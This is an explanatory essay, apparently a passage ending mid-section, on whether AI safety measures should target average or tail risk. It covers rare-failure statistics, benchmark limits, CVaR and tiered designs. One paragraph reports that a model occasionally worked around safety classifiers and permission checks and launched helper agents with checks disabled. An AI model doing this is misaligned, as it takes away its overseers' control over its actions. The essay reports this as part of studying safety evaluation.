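# Designing AI safety measures for the rare dangerous query rather than the average one

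## Why a low average failure rate can leave many dangerous failures

Large language models are computer programs that generate text. Developers train some of them further to answer requests, or queries, from the public, producing chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nearly all of these queries are harmless, such as requests for help with homework, recipes or computer code. A few are dangerous queries, meaning requests that could lead to serious harm if the model answered them fully. The user may intend harm, as when someone wants help making a nerve agent, or the response itself may cause it, as when a person in a mental health crisis gets advice that makes things worse.

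Developers guard against these harms by training the model to decline dangerous requests, by running classifiers (separate automated systems that judge whether a query or an answer is dangerous) and by testing before release. They can design these measures to improve average performance over the query distribution, the mix of requests that a model receives in use. They can also design them to improve performance in the tail, the small fraction of queries or outcomes with the highest risk or the greatest harm. A model can do very well on average and badly in the tail, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

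### How the same query gets different answers

A chat model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This is called sampling. Because sampling is random, an unchanged model can refuse a query one time and answer the same query another time.

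A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likelier tokens when it picks the next one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, which should make the answer identical every time. However, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that answers from commercial services still vary at that setting.

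A single answer is weak evidence about a query. A test that takes one answer per query records only a pass or a fail, so a query with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the unwanted behaviour will pass 999 times out of 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. The direct way to estimate it is to put the same query to the model many times and count how often the behaviour appears.

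Repeating the same prompts exposes some of these failures. In the first experiment of *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent a fixed set of prompts to one model, which failed about 5.5% of the time on average, even at temperature 0. They do not present this as a rate for models in general.

### What a benchmark average reports

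A benchmark is a fixed set of test queries with a rule for scoring the answers. Its main score is usually an average, the share of answers that passed. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, reports that 94.67% of the model's responses to harmful requests did not help with the harm. The requests covered 16 policy areas and were in seven languages. The previous release, Claude Opus 5, scored 96.34%.

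Most of that gap came from one area, illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then carry on into neighbouring practical detail. A reader who had only the two percentages could not know this, since a slight decline in all 16 areas would have produced the same pair. The percentages also carry no information about severity. A failed response lowers the score by the same amount whether it describes a safer way to inject a drug or helps with a weapon. (Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the responses it failed actively discouraged drug use.)

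The 94.67% figure comes from a test in which every query was harmful, so it does not mean that one conversation in twenty goes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise says that the error rates on its main safety benchmark are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI built that benchmark around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Converting a benchmark average into an average over real queries would require, among other things, the base rate, which is the share of real queries that are dangerous.

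### Two kinds of rarity

Even a true average over the query distribution doesn't show how failures are spread across queries. Suppose a brittle model always fails on one query in a million and never on the rest, while a noisy model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given query. The mean failure rate is the average over the query distribution of each query's chance of eliciting a failure (its elicitation probability), so it is one in a million for both models.

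The two models differ in almost every other way. To find the brittle model's fault, a tester has to try a wider range of queries, because repeating harmless ones will never reveal it. Once someone finds the bad query, the developer can block it, but a malicious user can also repeat it at will and post it online, making it more common than one query in a million. The noisy model has no bad query to find or block, so screening queries would achieve nothing, and only a check on its answers would help.

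Jones and colleagues use separate measures for the two situations. Their *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at one half, it is one in a million for the brittle model and zero for the noisy one. Their *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

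where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of those queries. If the queries are random draws from the query distribution, both models face the same aggregate risk before anyone knows which queries will arrive. As Jones and colleagues point out, this risk can be substantial even when no single query is likely to fail, because small probabilities compound.

Real models are a mixture, and there is good evidence that many queries have a small but nonzero chance of failing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most probable tokens, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The second figure may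 be somewhat high, because an automated judge scored the answers and had 10,000 chances per request to make an error. Such errors are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

Published results sometimes do not distinguish the share of prompts that can go wrong from the share of responses that do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's older Claude 2 model, whose model card reported failures on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many responses failed. Readers can therefore calculate the first share but not the second, which is the failure rate users encounter.

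### Five summaries of the same outcomes

Failures also differ in how much harm they do, so the choice of summary matters a great deal. The table gives invented results for two models that each answered 100 equally likely queries, with harm measured on an arbitrary scale.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with harm 0 | 97 | 80 |
| Answers with harm 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Answers with harm 100 | 1 | 0 |
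| **Mean failure rate** | 3% | 20% |
| **Expected harm** | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| **95% quantile** | 0 | 10 |
| **CVaR, worst 5%** | 24 | 10 |
| **Maximum** | 100 | 10 |

The *mean failure rate* counts every failure equally, and by that measure Model A looks far better. *Expected harm* is the sum of each outcome's probability times its severity. Model A's expected harm is 0.02 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.2 and Model B's is 0.20 × 10 = 2.0, so Model A is still better.

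The 95% *quantile* is the lowest level of harm that at least 95% of answers do not exceed. It is 0 for Model A, because 97 of its answers did no harm. Quantiles are often used to describe bad cases, but this one does not depend on how harmful the answers above it are. Model A's worst answer could have a harm of a million and the quantile would still be 0.

*CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, comes from finance and fixes that defect by averaging all the outcomes in the worst fraction of cases. Model A's worst five answers have harms of 100, 10, 10, 0 and 0, which average 24, while Model B's worst five each have a harm of 10. The *maximum* is the harm of the single worst outcome, and Model B is safer by both CVaR and the maximum.

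CVaR depends on what share of the worst answers it covers. Over the worst 20%, Model A again does better, at 6 against 10, and over all 100 answers CVaR is just expected harm. The data don't determine that share, so someone has to choose it. Expected harm can also change which model it favours without any change in the failure rates. If Model A's one grave answer had a harm above 180 instead of 100, Model B would have the lower expected harm as well. So an average weighted by severity can favour the model with the safer tail, provided that the worst outcomes are bad enough and somebody has measured them. Whether real harms follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases make up much of the total, is an empirical question.

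### The arithmetic of scale

Let a model fail on average once in a million queries, and let it answer a million queries. The expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The chance of at least one failure is smaller than that might suggest:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

Some batches of a million will contain two or three failures, and about 37% will contain none. Angell and colleagues work through the same example in a footnote and put the chance of at least one failure at roughly 1, but 1 is the expected number of failures. The two are nearly equal only when both are small.

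If one query in a million causes a failure, a billion queries will produce 1,000 failures on average, and the chance of none is about 1 in 10^434. A typical batch of that size would contain between 940 and 1,060. A billion queries is modest for a popular service. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. At the same failure rate, that would have meant 2,500 failures a day, or about one every 35 seconds.

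The expected count depends only on the mean rate, but the 63% figure also assumes that failures occur independently, which they may not. If a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) spreads online, failures will cluster. A model that averages one failure a day could have a thousand on one day in a thousand and none on the others. The chance of any failure on a given day would then be 0.1%, and users would see a long period without failures before the day with a thousand.

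A very low failure rate can still produce many failures when a model is used at scale. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launched helper agents with those checks switched off. If the same ceiling held over a billion completions, there could be up to 100,000 such episodes. Anthropic judged that the ones it caught were attempts to finish the user's task and served no separate goal.

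### What a clean test shows

Developers can hardly test at the scale of deployment. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of their paper, describes a jailbreaking technique that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in the real world. A test with no failures therefore does not rule out failures after release.

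Suppose the model passes n independent trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of passing all n would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The usual convention is to reject any p that would make this result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives p = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising in 1983. If there are no failures in 3,000 trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but we can't set a tighter limit. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the same test 74% of the time.

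The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The confidence level doesn't have to be 95%, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a commentary on early clinical trials, gives a formula for other levels. At 99%, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

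Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. Even at one in a million, a billion queries would produce about a thousand failures. A developer whose service handles a billion queries a day would need about three billion trials with no failures, equal to three days of traffic, to show that it should expect at most one failure a day. Methods such as importance sampling, which draws rare answers on purpose and then reweights them, are meant to reduce the number of trials needed.

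When a model passes a benchmark without a failure, that is strong evidence against common failures, and Kaur thinks some critics go too far by dismissing benchmarks altogether. A model that fails 1% of the time would get through AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, without a failure in only 0.5% of runs. That figure rises to 59.4% for a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts and 94.9% for one that fails once in 10,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Such sets are large enough to detect frequent failures but orders of magnitude too small to detect the rarest.

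These calculations are optimistic because they assume that the trials are independent. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that passes one of them will probably pass the others. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 trials are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound weakens from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300. Engineers who certify machinery by running it without failure have a related worry. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) observes that developers may already have tuned a system to pass.

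The bound also applies only to the distribution that the test queries came from. If real queries differ, a test with no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate in use without a further assumption connecting the two distributions. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is unsurprising because the benchmarks imitate attackers. The comparison doesn't show how closely they resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

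## The case for the average, the case for the tail, and tiered designs between them

Since testing cannot rule out the rarest failures, developers must decide how much usefulness to give up to prevent them. Tiered designs are meant to limit this loss by applying light measures to ordinary queries and strict ones to suspicious queries. Few people defend designing for the average query, or for the rare dangerous one, without reservations.

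### The case for the average

Almost everyone who uses a chat model is harmless, so a measure that applies to every query mostly burdens harmless people. A nursing student who asks how a toxin works and gets no answer is worse off, even though the refusal looks safe on a benchmark. *Worst-Case Distributed Systems Design*, a post about computer engineering, illustrates the trade-off with a bicycle helmet. The helmet helps in many collisions but not in one with an eighteen-wheel lorry, and protection strong enough for that would make the bicycle much harder to ride.

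Averages are also easy to measure. Suppose graders score 10,000 answers from each of two versions of a model, and the failure rate falls from 5% to 4%. That difference is more than three times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), so it is very probably real. The graders would need to score about 500 million answers from each version to be as confident of a fall from 1 in a million to 0.8 in a million. Developers improve models by trying changes and keeping those that help, which is hard to do when they can't measure the effect.

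Small harms also add up. If one answer in a thousand wastes an hour of somebody's time, a billion answers a day waste a million hours, or about 114 years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that diffuse harms such as entrenched discrimination, job losses and eroding trust matter far more than catastrophes if AI develops as earlier technologies did. This supports paying attention to common outcomes but not relying on benchmark averages, because a model may answer faultlessly every time and still do harm, for example when a manager uses it to spy on staff.

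Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can recognise misuse. In their example, an attacker scans social media, picks a company employee to target with a fraudulent email, and asks a model to write a persuasive message. None of these steps is malicious in itself, and the model can't determine whether the message is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that controls on the model will either block too many legitimate uses or fail against people who split a harmful job into innocent pieces. They would put the main defences downstream, in email filters, browser protections and screening of orders for dangerous biological materials. They still credit training models to refuse with reducing harmful output and slowing down casual attackers.

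A related argument concerns *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds beyond what people could do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that information about bioweapons is already widely available online, and say that this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk. A dangerous answer should indeed count for the increase in risk it causes, not for the whole attack, but the size of that increase depends on the model. A model that repeats what a search engine would find adds little, while one that can work out why a laboratory procedure failed adds more. The comparison with the internet therefore gets weaker as models improve.

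A final worry is that precaution has no natural stopping point. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version, which covered people who knowingly aided a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions on AI to say in advance where they would stop. They are writing about governments, but a company that sets its own safeguards has the same problem, because someone can always imagine a worse misuse.

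### Safe RLHF and the limit on expected cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the average view a precise technical form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the chat model towards answers with high predicted scores. A single preference mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful in the narrow sense, but a refusal is safer.

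Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to judge the two qualities separately, and used the judgements to train two scoring models. The reward R(y, x) measures how helpful answer y is to prompt x. The cost C(y, x) measures how harmful it is, with positive values for harmful answers and negative values for harmless ones. They first stated their goal in a strict form:

maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y

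This would rule out every harmful answer. But reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee anything about all possible answers, so they replaced the limit with one on the average:

maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to (the average of C(y, x)) + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger d requires a lower average cost. To enforce the limit, the training procedure rewards the model for R − λC, raising the weight λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, still limit expected cost, and they describe λ as a "shadow price for harmfulness", the amount of reward that the developer will give up to reduce the cost by one unit.

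Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and human evaluators judged the resulting model more helpful and less harmful. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the successful attacks to its training prompts. An average over training prompts can therefore give dangerous queries far more weight than they have in real traffic.

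Harmless answers can offset harmful ones in the average. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +20, the average is −0.79, which satisfies the limit when d is 0.5. The cost is also a poor measure of severity. The cost model learns mainly from comparisons, so the gap between two costs reflects how reliably people would call one answer more harmful than the other. If people agreed as reliably that an insult is worse than a greeting as that a nerve agent recipe is worse than an insult, the two gaps could be equal. Later methods tighten the constraint, partly because Safe RLHF is not formally guaranteed to meet even its own limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out.

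### When an average is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano describes when it is enough for an AI system to behave well on average. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Developers can then let the system make mistakes, collect the results and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

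His formal version uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions the system makes, ρ is the largest difference that a single decision can make to the outcome, and k is the number of decisions that go by before developers can retrain the system on what happened. The goal is for the system to fall short of an ideally aligned one by no more than a constant multiple of

ρk√T

Because this grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks over time. If ρ = 1 and k = 100, and we ignore the constant, the loss after a million decisions is at most 100,000, or 0.1 per decision, and after 100 million it is at most 0.01 per decision. But if a single decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be as large as the total at stake, and the bound would be useless. The standard proof of such bounds also requires convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack. Christiano expects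 a similar bound to hold for them but doesn't prove it.

A chat model's bad answer is low-stakes if the developer can notice it and correct the model before much damage is done. A bad cake recipe easily meets this test, but a working recipe for a nerve agent doesn't, because retraining the model won't take the recipe back. Christiano also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety, since the world could still get worse in thousands of small steps that nobody understands. Narayanan and Kapoor fear something similar.

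### The case for the tail

The simplest argument for designing for the tail is that some harms are irreversible. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that gives good advice on nearly every project but might, very rarely, propose something that causes harm on a vast scale. ARC defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and argues that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of such behaviour. In a later post, ARC adds that a model will often answer far more queries in use than it saw in training, so developers can't rely on training to make such behaviour rare enough.

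Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines, so 99% reliability is two nines and 99.99% is four. For most products there is some number of nines beyond which further improvement isn't worth the cost. They argue that existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, have no such point because they "cannot be tolerated even once". If catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes them ten times rarer and the expected wait ten times longer. Going from a 1% chance a year to 0.1% extends the wait from about 100 years to 1,000, and the next nine extends it to 10,000.

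This is a good argument about existential risks, but most dangerous queries don't involve them. A model that helps someone steal a password has done real harm, but a society would presumably accept some rate of such failures in exchange for a useful tool. Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that no real system can reach zero risk, so a developer aiming for "never" knows to reduce risk but not when to stop.

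They also offer a rough equation in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. As the ability to cope approaches zero, risk grows without limit. They call the equation notional, and it isn't suitable for calculation, but it helps show where advocates of designing for the tail disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor's downstream defences would increase society's ability to cope. Advocates of designing for the tail doubt that this ability can grow fast enough, or that it exists at all for the worst outcomes.

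Failure rates usually describe queries drawn at random, but attackers choose theirs. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that the frequency of bad cases matters when a random process picks among possibilities, but matters much less when someone is searching for a bad one, because the main question is then whether they can find it. A method of writing prompts that succeeds once in 10,000 tries will probably give a working jailbreak to an attacker who can try it 10,000 times. ARC notes that users may search with more resources than the red team that attacked the model before release.

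General progress shows little sign of solving this by itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that language models and superhuman game-playing programs were highly vulnerable to attack. It concludes that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average-case capability.

Rare cases cause trouble even without attackers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of stop signs. A self-driving car may see one that is tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer, and in some of these cases it should not stop. Each case is rare, but there are a great many of them, and huge driving datasets had not made cars reliable on all of them.

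Designers can also plan for the worst case without expecting it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* uses cryptography as an example. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is usually false, because a method that is secure under that assumption will also be secure in easier conditions. The analogy is limited because encryption barely burdens its users, while a chat model that treats every user as an attacker burdens them greatly.

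### Tiered designs

A strict measure uses far fewer resources if it applies to few queries. A check that doubles the computation for a query adds 100% to the total when it runs on every query, but 1% when it runs on one in a hundred. Tiered designs are attractive for this reason, and researchers had the idea well before current chat models. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose detectors that spot unusual inputs and then call in a human or switch the system to more cautious behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues add that such detectors need a low false alarm rate, because operators who hear too many false alarms stop paying attention.

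Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a prominent example of a tiered design. Classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, and about distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead, and the user gets a notice. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to the older model.

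The article also describes the filters as quite sensitive and frustrating for users, though within Anthropic's rights. It objects much more strongly to a safeguard, hidden from users, that made Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. Anthropic soon moved these requests to a classifier as well. A tiered design requires somebody to decide which subjects count as dangerous, and Interconnects suspects that commercial interests influenced the choice.

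Screening also limits how safe a tiered design can be. If it misses 5% of dangerous queries and the model answers half of those, at least 2.5% of dangerous queries will succeed, however strict the measures on flagged queries are. Attackers have a strong incentive to look for queries that the screening misses.

### Five decision rules applied to one choice

Suppose a developer must choose among four policies. *Open* answers nearly everything, *Tiered* is strict only with suspicious queries, *Strict* refuses anything close to a dangerous subject, and *Closed* refuses every query. The table gives invented results per million queries, with the harm of one needless refusal set at 1. Fractions are long-run averages, so 0.1 grave answers per million means one grave answer in ten million queries.

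| Per million queries | Open | Tiered | Strict | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals (harm 1 each) | 0 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Mildly harmful answers (harm 10 each) | 1,000 | 900 | 300 | 0 |
| Grave answers (harm 100,000 each) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Mean failure rate** | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10% | 100% |
| **Severity-weighted expectation** (total harm) | 110,000 | 24,000 | 104,000 | 1,000,000 |
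| **CVaR**, worst 5% of queries | 2.2 | 0.48 | 1.07 | 1 |
| **Hard threshold**: grave answers below 1 in 50 million | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| **Minimax**: largest possible harm | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

Open clearly has the lowest *mean failure rate*, which counts refusals and harmful answers equally. Tiered has by far the lowest *severity-weighted expectation*, which is the expected harm. Its extra refusals add 5,000 to that total, while the grave answers it prevents would have added 90,000.

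Tiered also scores best on *CVaR* over the worst 5% of queries, but Closed scores best over any share below about 2.4%, because its worst outcomes are only refusals. A narrow CVaR leaves out nearly all the harmless people Closed turns away, so a developer who uses it needs another measure to account for them.

A *hard threshold* sets a limit that a policy must meet, then picks the policy with the best average among those that pass. Here, that policy is Strict. Christiano has proposed a rule of this kind, quoted in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, under which the model should always behave acceptably and should earn a high reward on average. This is nearly the same as the strict goal that Dai and colleagues stated but abandoned as too hard to train for, so the two sides want much the same thing, at least on paper. If "always" is taken literally, however, Strict fails too,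 and only Closed is left.

*Minimax* means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Here that policy is Closed, and it would still be Closed if the other policies gave only one grave answer in a trillion queries. This result assumes that a refusal never does grave harm. If a person in crisis could die for lack of an answer, all four policies would have an equally bad worst case, and minimax could not be used to choose between them.

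### Whether severity weighting already covers the tail

A defender of averages can reply that the mean failure rate is the wrong average. Weighting each outcome by its severity gives the tail due weight, so a separate rule for it seems unnecessary. In the table, a single grave answer accounts for 91% of Open's expected harm. Irreversible harms should be assigned a higher severity, and queries that attackers seek out should be assigned a higher probability.

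In principle, this is right. Someone who knew every probability and severity would have little use for the other rules, unless they thought certain harms should never be traded against convenience. But nobody knows these numbers well. If only the harm of a grave answer changes and the rest of the table stays the same, Open is best when that harm is below about 4,400, Tiered up to about 990,000, Strict up to about 90 million, and Closed beyond that. The highest of these thresholds is about 20,000 times the lowest.

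Uncertainty on this scale is realistic. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that good probability estimates come from many similar past events, as with car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. Catastrophic AI risk has neither, and they report that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that it may be unclear whether a restriction raises or lowers risk, because defenders lose useful tools too.

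Testing only loosely limits the estimate of expected harm. If the developer tries the Tiered policy on three million representative queries and sees no grave answers, the rule of three puts the rate below about one in a million. With a severity of 100,000, the expected harm could be anywhere from 14,000 to 114,000 per million queries, and the top of that range is above the figure for Strict. The right probabilities also depend on how attackers respond to the policy, which the developer can't learn from past traffic. If the severity of a catastrophe is infinite, every policy with any chance of one has the same infinite expected harm.

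This scepticism is a problem for both sides, because if the probabilities are too uncertain to justify strict safeguards, they are also too uncertain to show that tail risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turned out to be wrong.

A hard threshold on the rate of grave answers implies a judgement about their severity, even though the developer never puts a number on it. A developer whose threshold leads to Strict instead of Tiered is acting as if a grave answer were at least 990,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. It is probably better to state that judgement openly, so that other people can dispute it.

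### The Pascal-style objection

Severity weighting also faces the objection that a large enough imagined catastrophe could justify any restriction on AI, however improbable the catastrophe was. The reasoning resembles Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it reasonable to believe in God. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, and they call the numbers people attach to AI catastrophes "pseudo-quantification".

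*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people call risks Pascalian far too freely. Risks of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 are nowhere near Pascalian, though the post suggests that a risk of about 1 in 10 billion would be. If a risk is ten times less likely, a precaution against it is a tenth as valuable, other things being equal, but not worthless.

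A service that answers a billion queries a day and gives a gravely harmful answer to one in ten billion will give about 37 such answers a year. A harm that seems too unlikely to act on for a single query can therefore be close to certain across the whole service.

But most grave answers would not lead to a catastrophe. The user would have to want to cause one, obtain the materials, succeed at the practical work and get past every later defence. If one such answer in a million led to mass deaths, the yearly risk in this example would be about 1 in 27,000, which is small but well within the range safety engineers take seriously. Nobody knows the true fraction. The objection is therefore strong against a precaution justified only by the size of an imagined disaster, and much weaker when someone can describe the query, the harm and the steps between them.

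### The facts that would settle much of the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how many refusals are worth accepting to prevent one death, but much of it is about facts. If a few extreme cases cause most of the harm from AI use, even someone who cares only about expected harm should concentrate on the tail. If the harm is spread over millions of ordinary answers, the average is a better guide. The choice also depends on how much a model adds to what a capable attacker could do without it.

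Other questions concern what developers can measure and build. If they could estimate the rate of rare failures before release, they could enforce a hard threshold and calculate a severity-weighted average with more confidence. Separate measures for the tail would be mostly redundant if training for typical performance removed rare failures along with common ones. If that training only made rare failures harder to find, a good average would give developers unwarranted confidence. Tiered designs depend on whether a check that uses little compute can identify dangerous queries that attackers try to disguise, and on how much harmless users lose when the check wrongly flags their queries.

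## Whether harm from AI use is concentrated in a few extreme cases

The death tolls of terrorist attacks vary far more than people's heights do. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) imagine a United States in which heights follow the same kind of distribution as those death tolls. The average height would be roughly the same as now, but nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Harm from AI use could be distributed like heights or like death tolls from attacks. If it is distributed like the death tolls, a developer can study thousands of ordinary cases and still learn little about the total harm.

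### The Pareto distribution

The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Its survival function, the chance that an outcome X exceeds some level x, is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m

Here m is the smallest possible outcome, and α, the tail index, sets how quickly large outcomes become rare. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, however large x is.

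The mean is αm/(α − 1) if the index α is above 1, and infinite if it is 1 or less. We can see why by sorting the outcomes into bands from m to 2m, 2m to 4m, and so on. When the index is exactly 1, each band holds half as many outcomes as the band below it, but they are twice as large. Every band therefore adds the same amount to the mean, and since there are infinitely many bands, the mean is infinite. With a lower index, each band adds more than the one below it. With a higher index, each band adds less, so the sum is finite, but it can converge very slowly. At an index of 1.1, for example, each band still adds 93% as much as the one below it.

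The top fraction q of outcomes by size makes up a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the total. The table illustrates this for m = 1.

| Tail index | Mean | Share of total from the top 1% | Share from the top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 28% |

Suppose the harm per incident follows the distribution in the last row. Half of all incidents then have a harm below 1.9, and only 7% exceed the mean of 11. A sample of 1,000 incidents typically has a mean of about 6, and a sample of a million has a mean of about 8. About ten in eleven large samples give a mean that is too low, because they miss the enormous incidents that account for much of the true average. The rest include such an incident and may give a mean that is far too high.

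Collecting more data helps little. For a quantity like height, 100 times as many observations reduce the typical error of the mean to a tenth. For a quantity with a tail index of 1.1, the same reduction takes 100 billion times as many.

### The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

In *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman examines cost-benefit analysis when the possible loss has no plausible upper bound. His "dismal theorem" holds that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from very unlikely catastrophes is infinite, whatever happens in ordinary cases.

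A simplified version starts with future consumption e^y, where the growth y is uncertain. If y followed a bell curve with a known variance, severe collapses would be extremely rare. But people have to estimate the variance from limited data, and averaging over its possible values gives a curve whose tail shrinks only as a power of y. An extra unit of consumption is also worth more the poorer people are. In a common formula its value is e^(−ηy), where η measures their aversion to risk. As y falls towards minus infinity, that value grows exponentially while the probability shrinks much more slowly, so the expected value of keeping one more unit for the future is infinite.

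In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepts that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. In a later paper, Nordhaus attributes the infinite expected loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure. If the loss has a ceiling, or if the tail is thin enough, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis can proceed. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimated tail indices for the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Two of three climate-economy models did not support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates, and a wider set of published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

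Nordhaus is right that the expected loss is finite, since no misuse of AI can kill more people than there are. But it is still hard to estimate. With a tail index of 0.62, raising the maximum death toll tenfold raises the mean about 2.4 times, so the estimate depends heavily on a worst case that nobody has observed. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities, and the argument here needs only the weaker claim that a fat tail can dominate an expected value without making it infinite.

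### Attacks, wars, epidemics and cyber losses

AI misuse would often cause harm through kinds of events that researchers have already measured. Some researchers publish 1/α or α + 1 instead of the tail index, α, so their figures are converted to α below.

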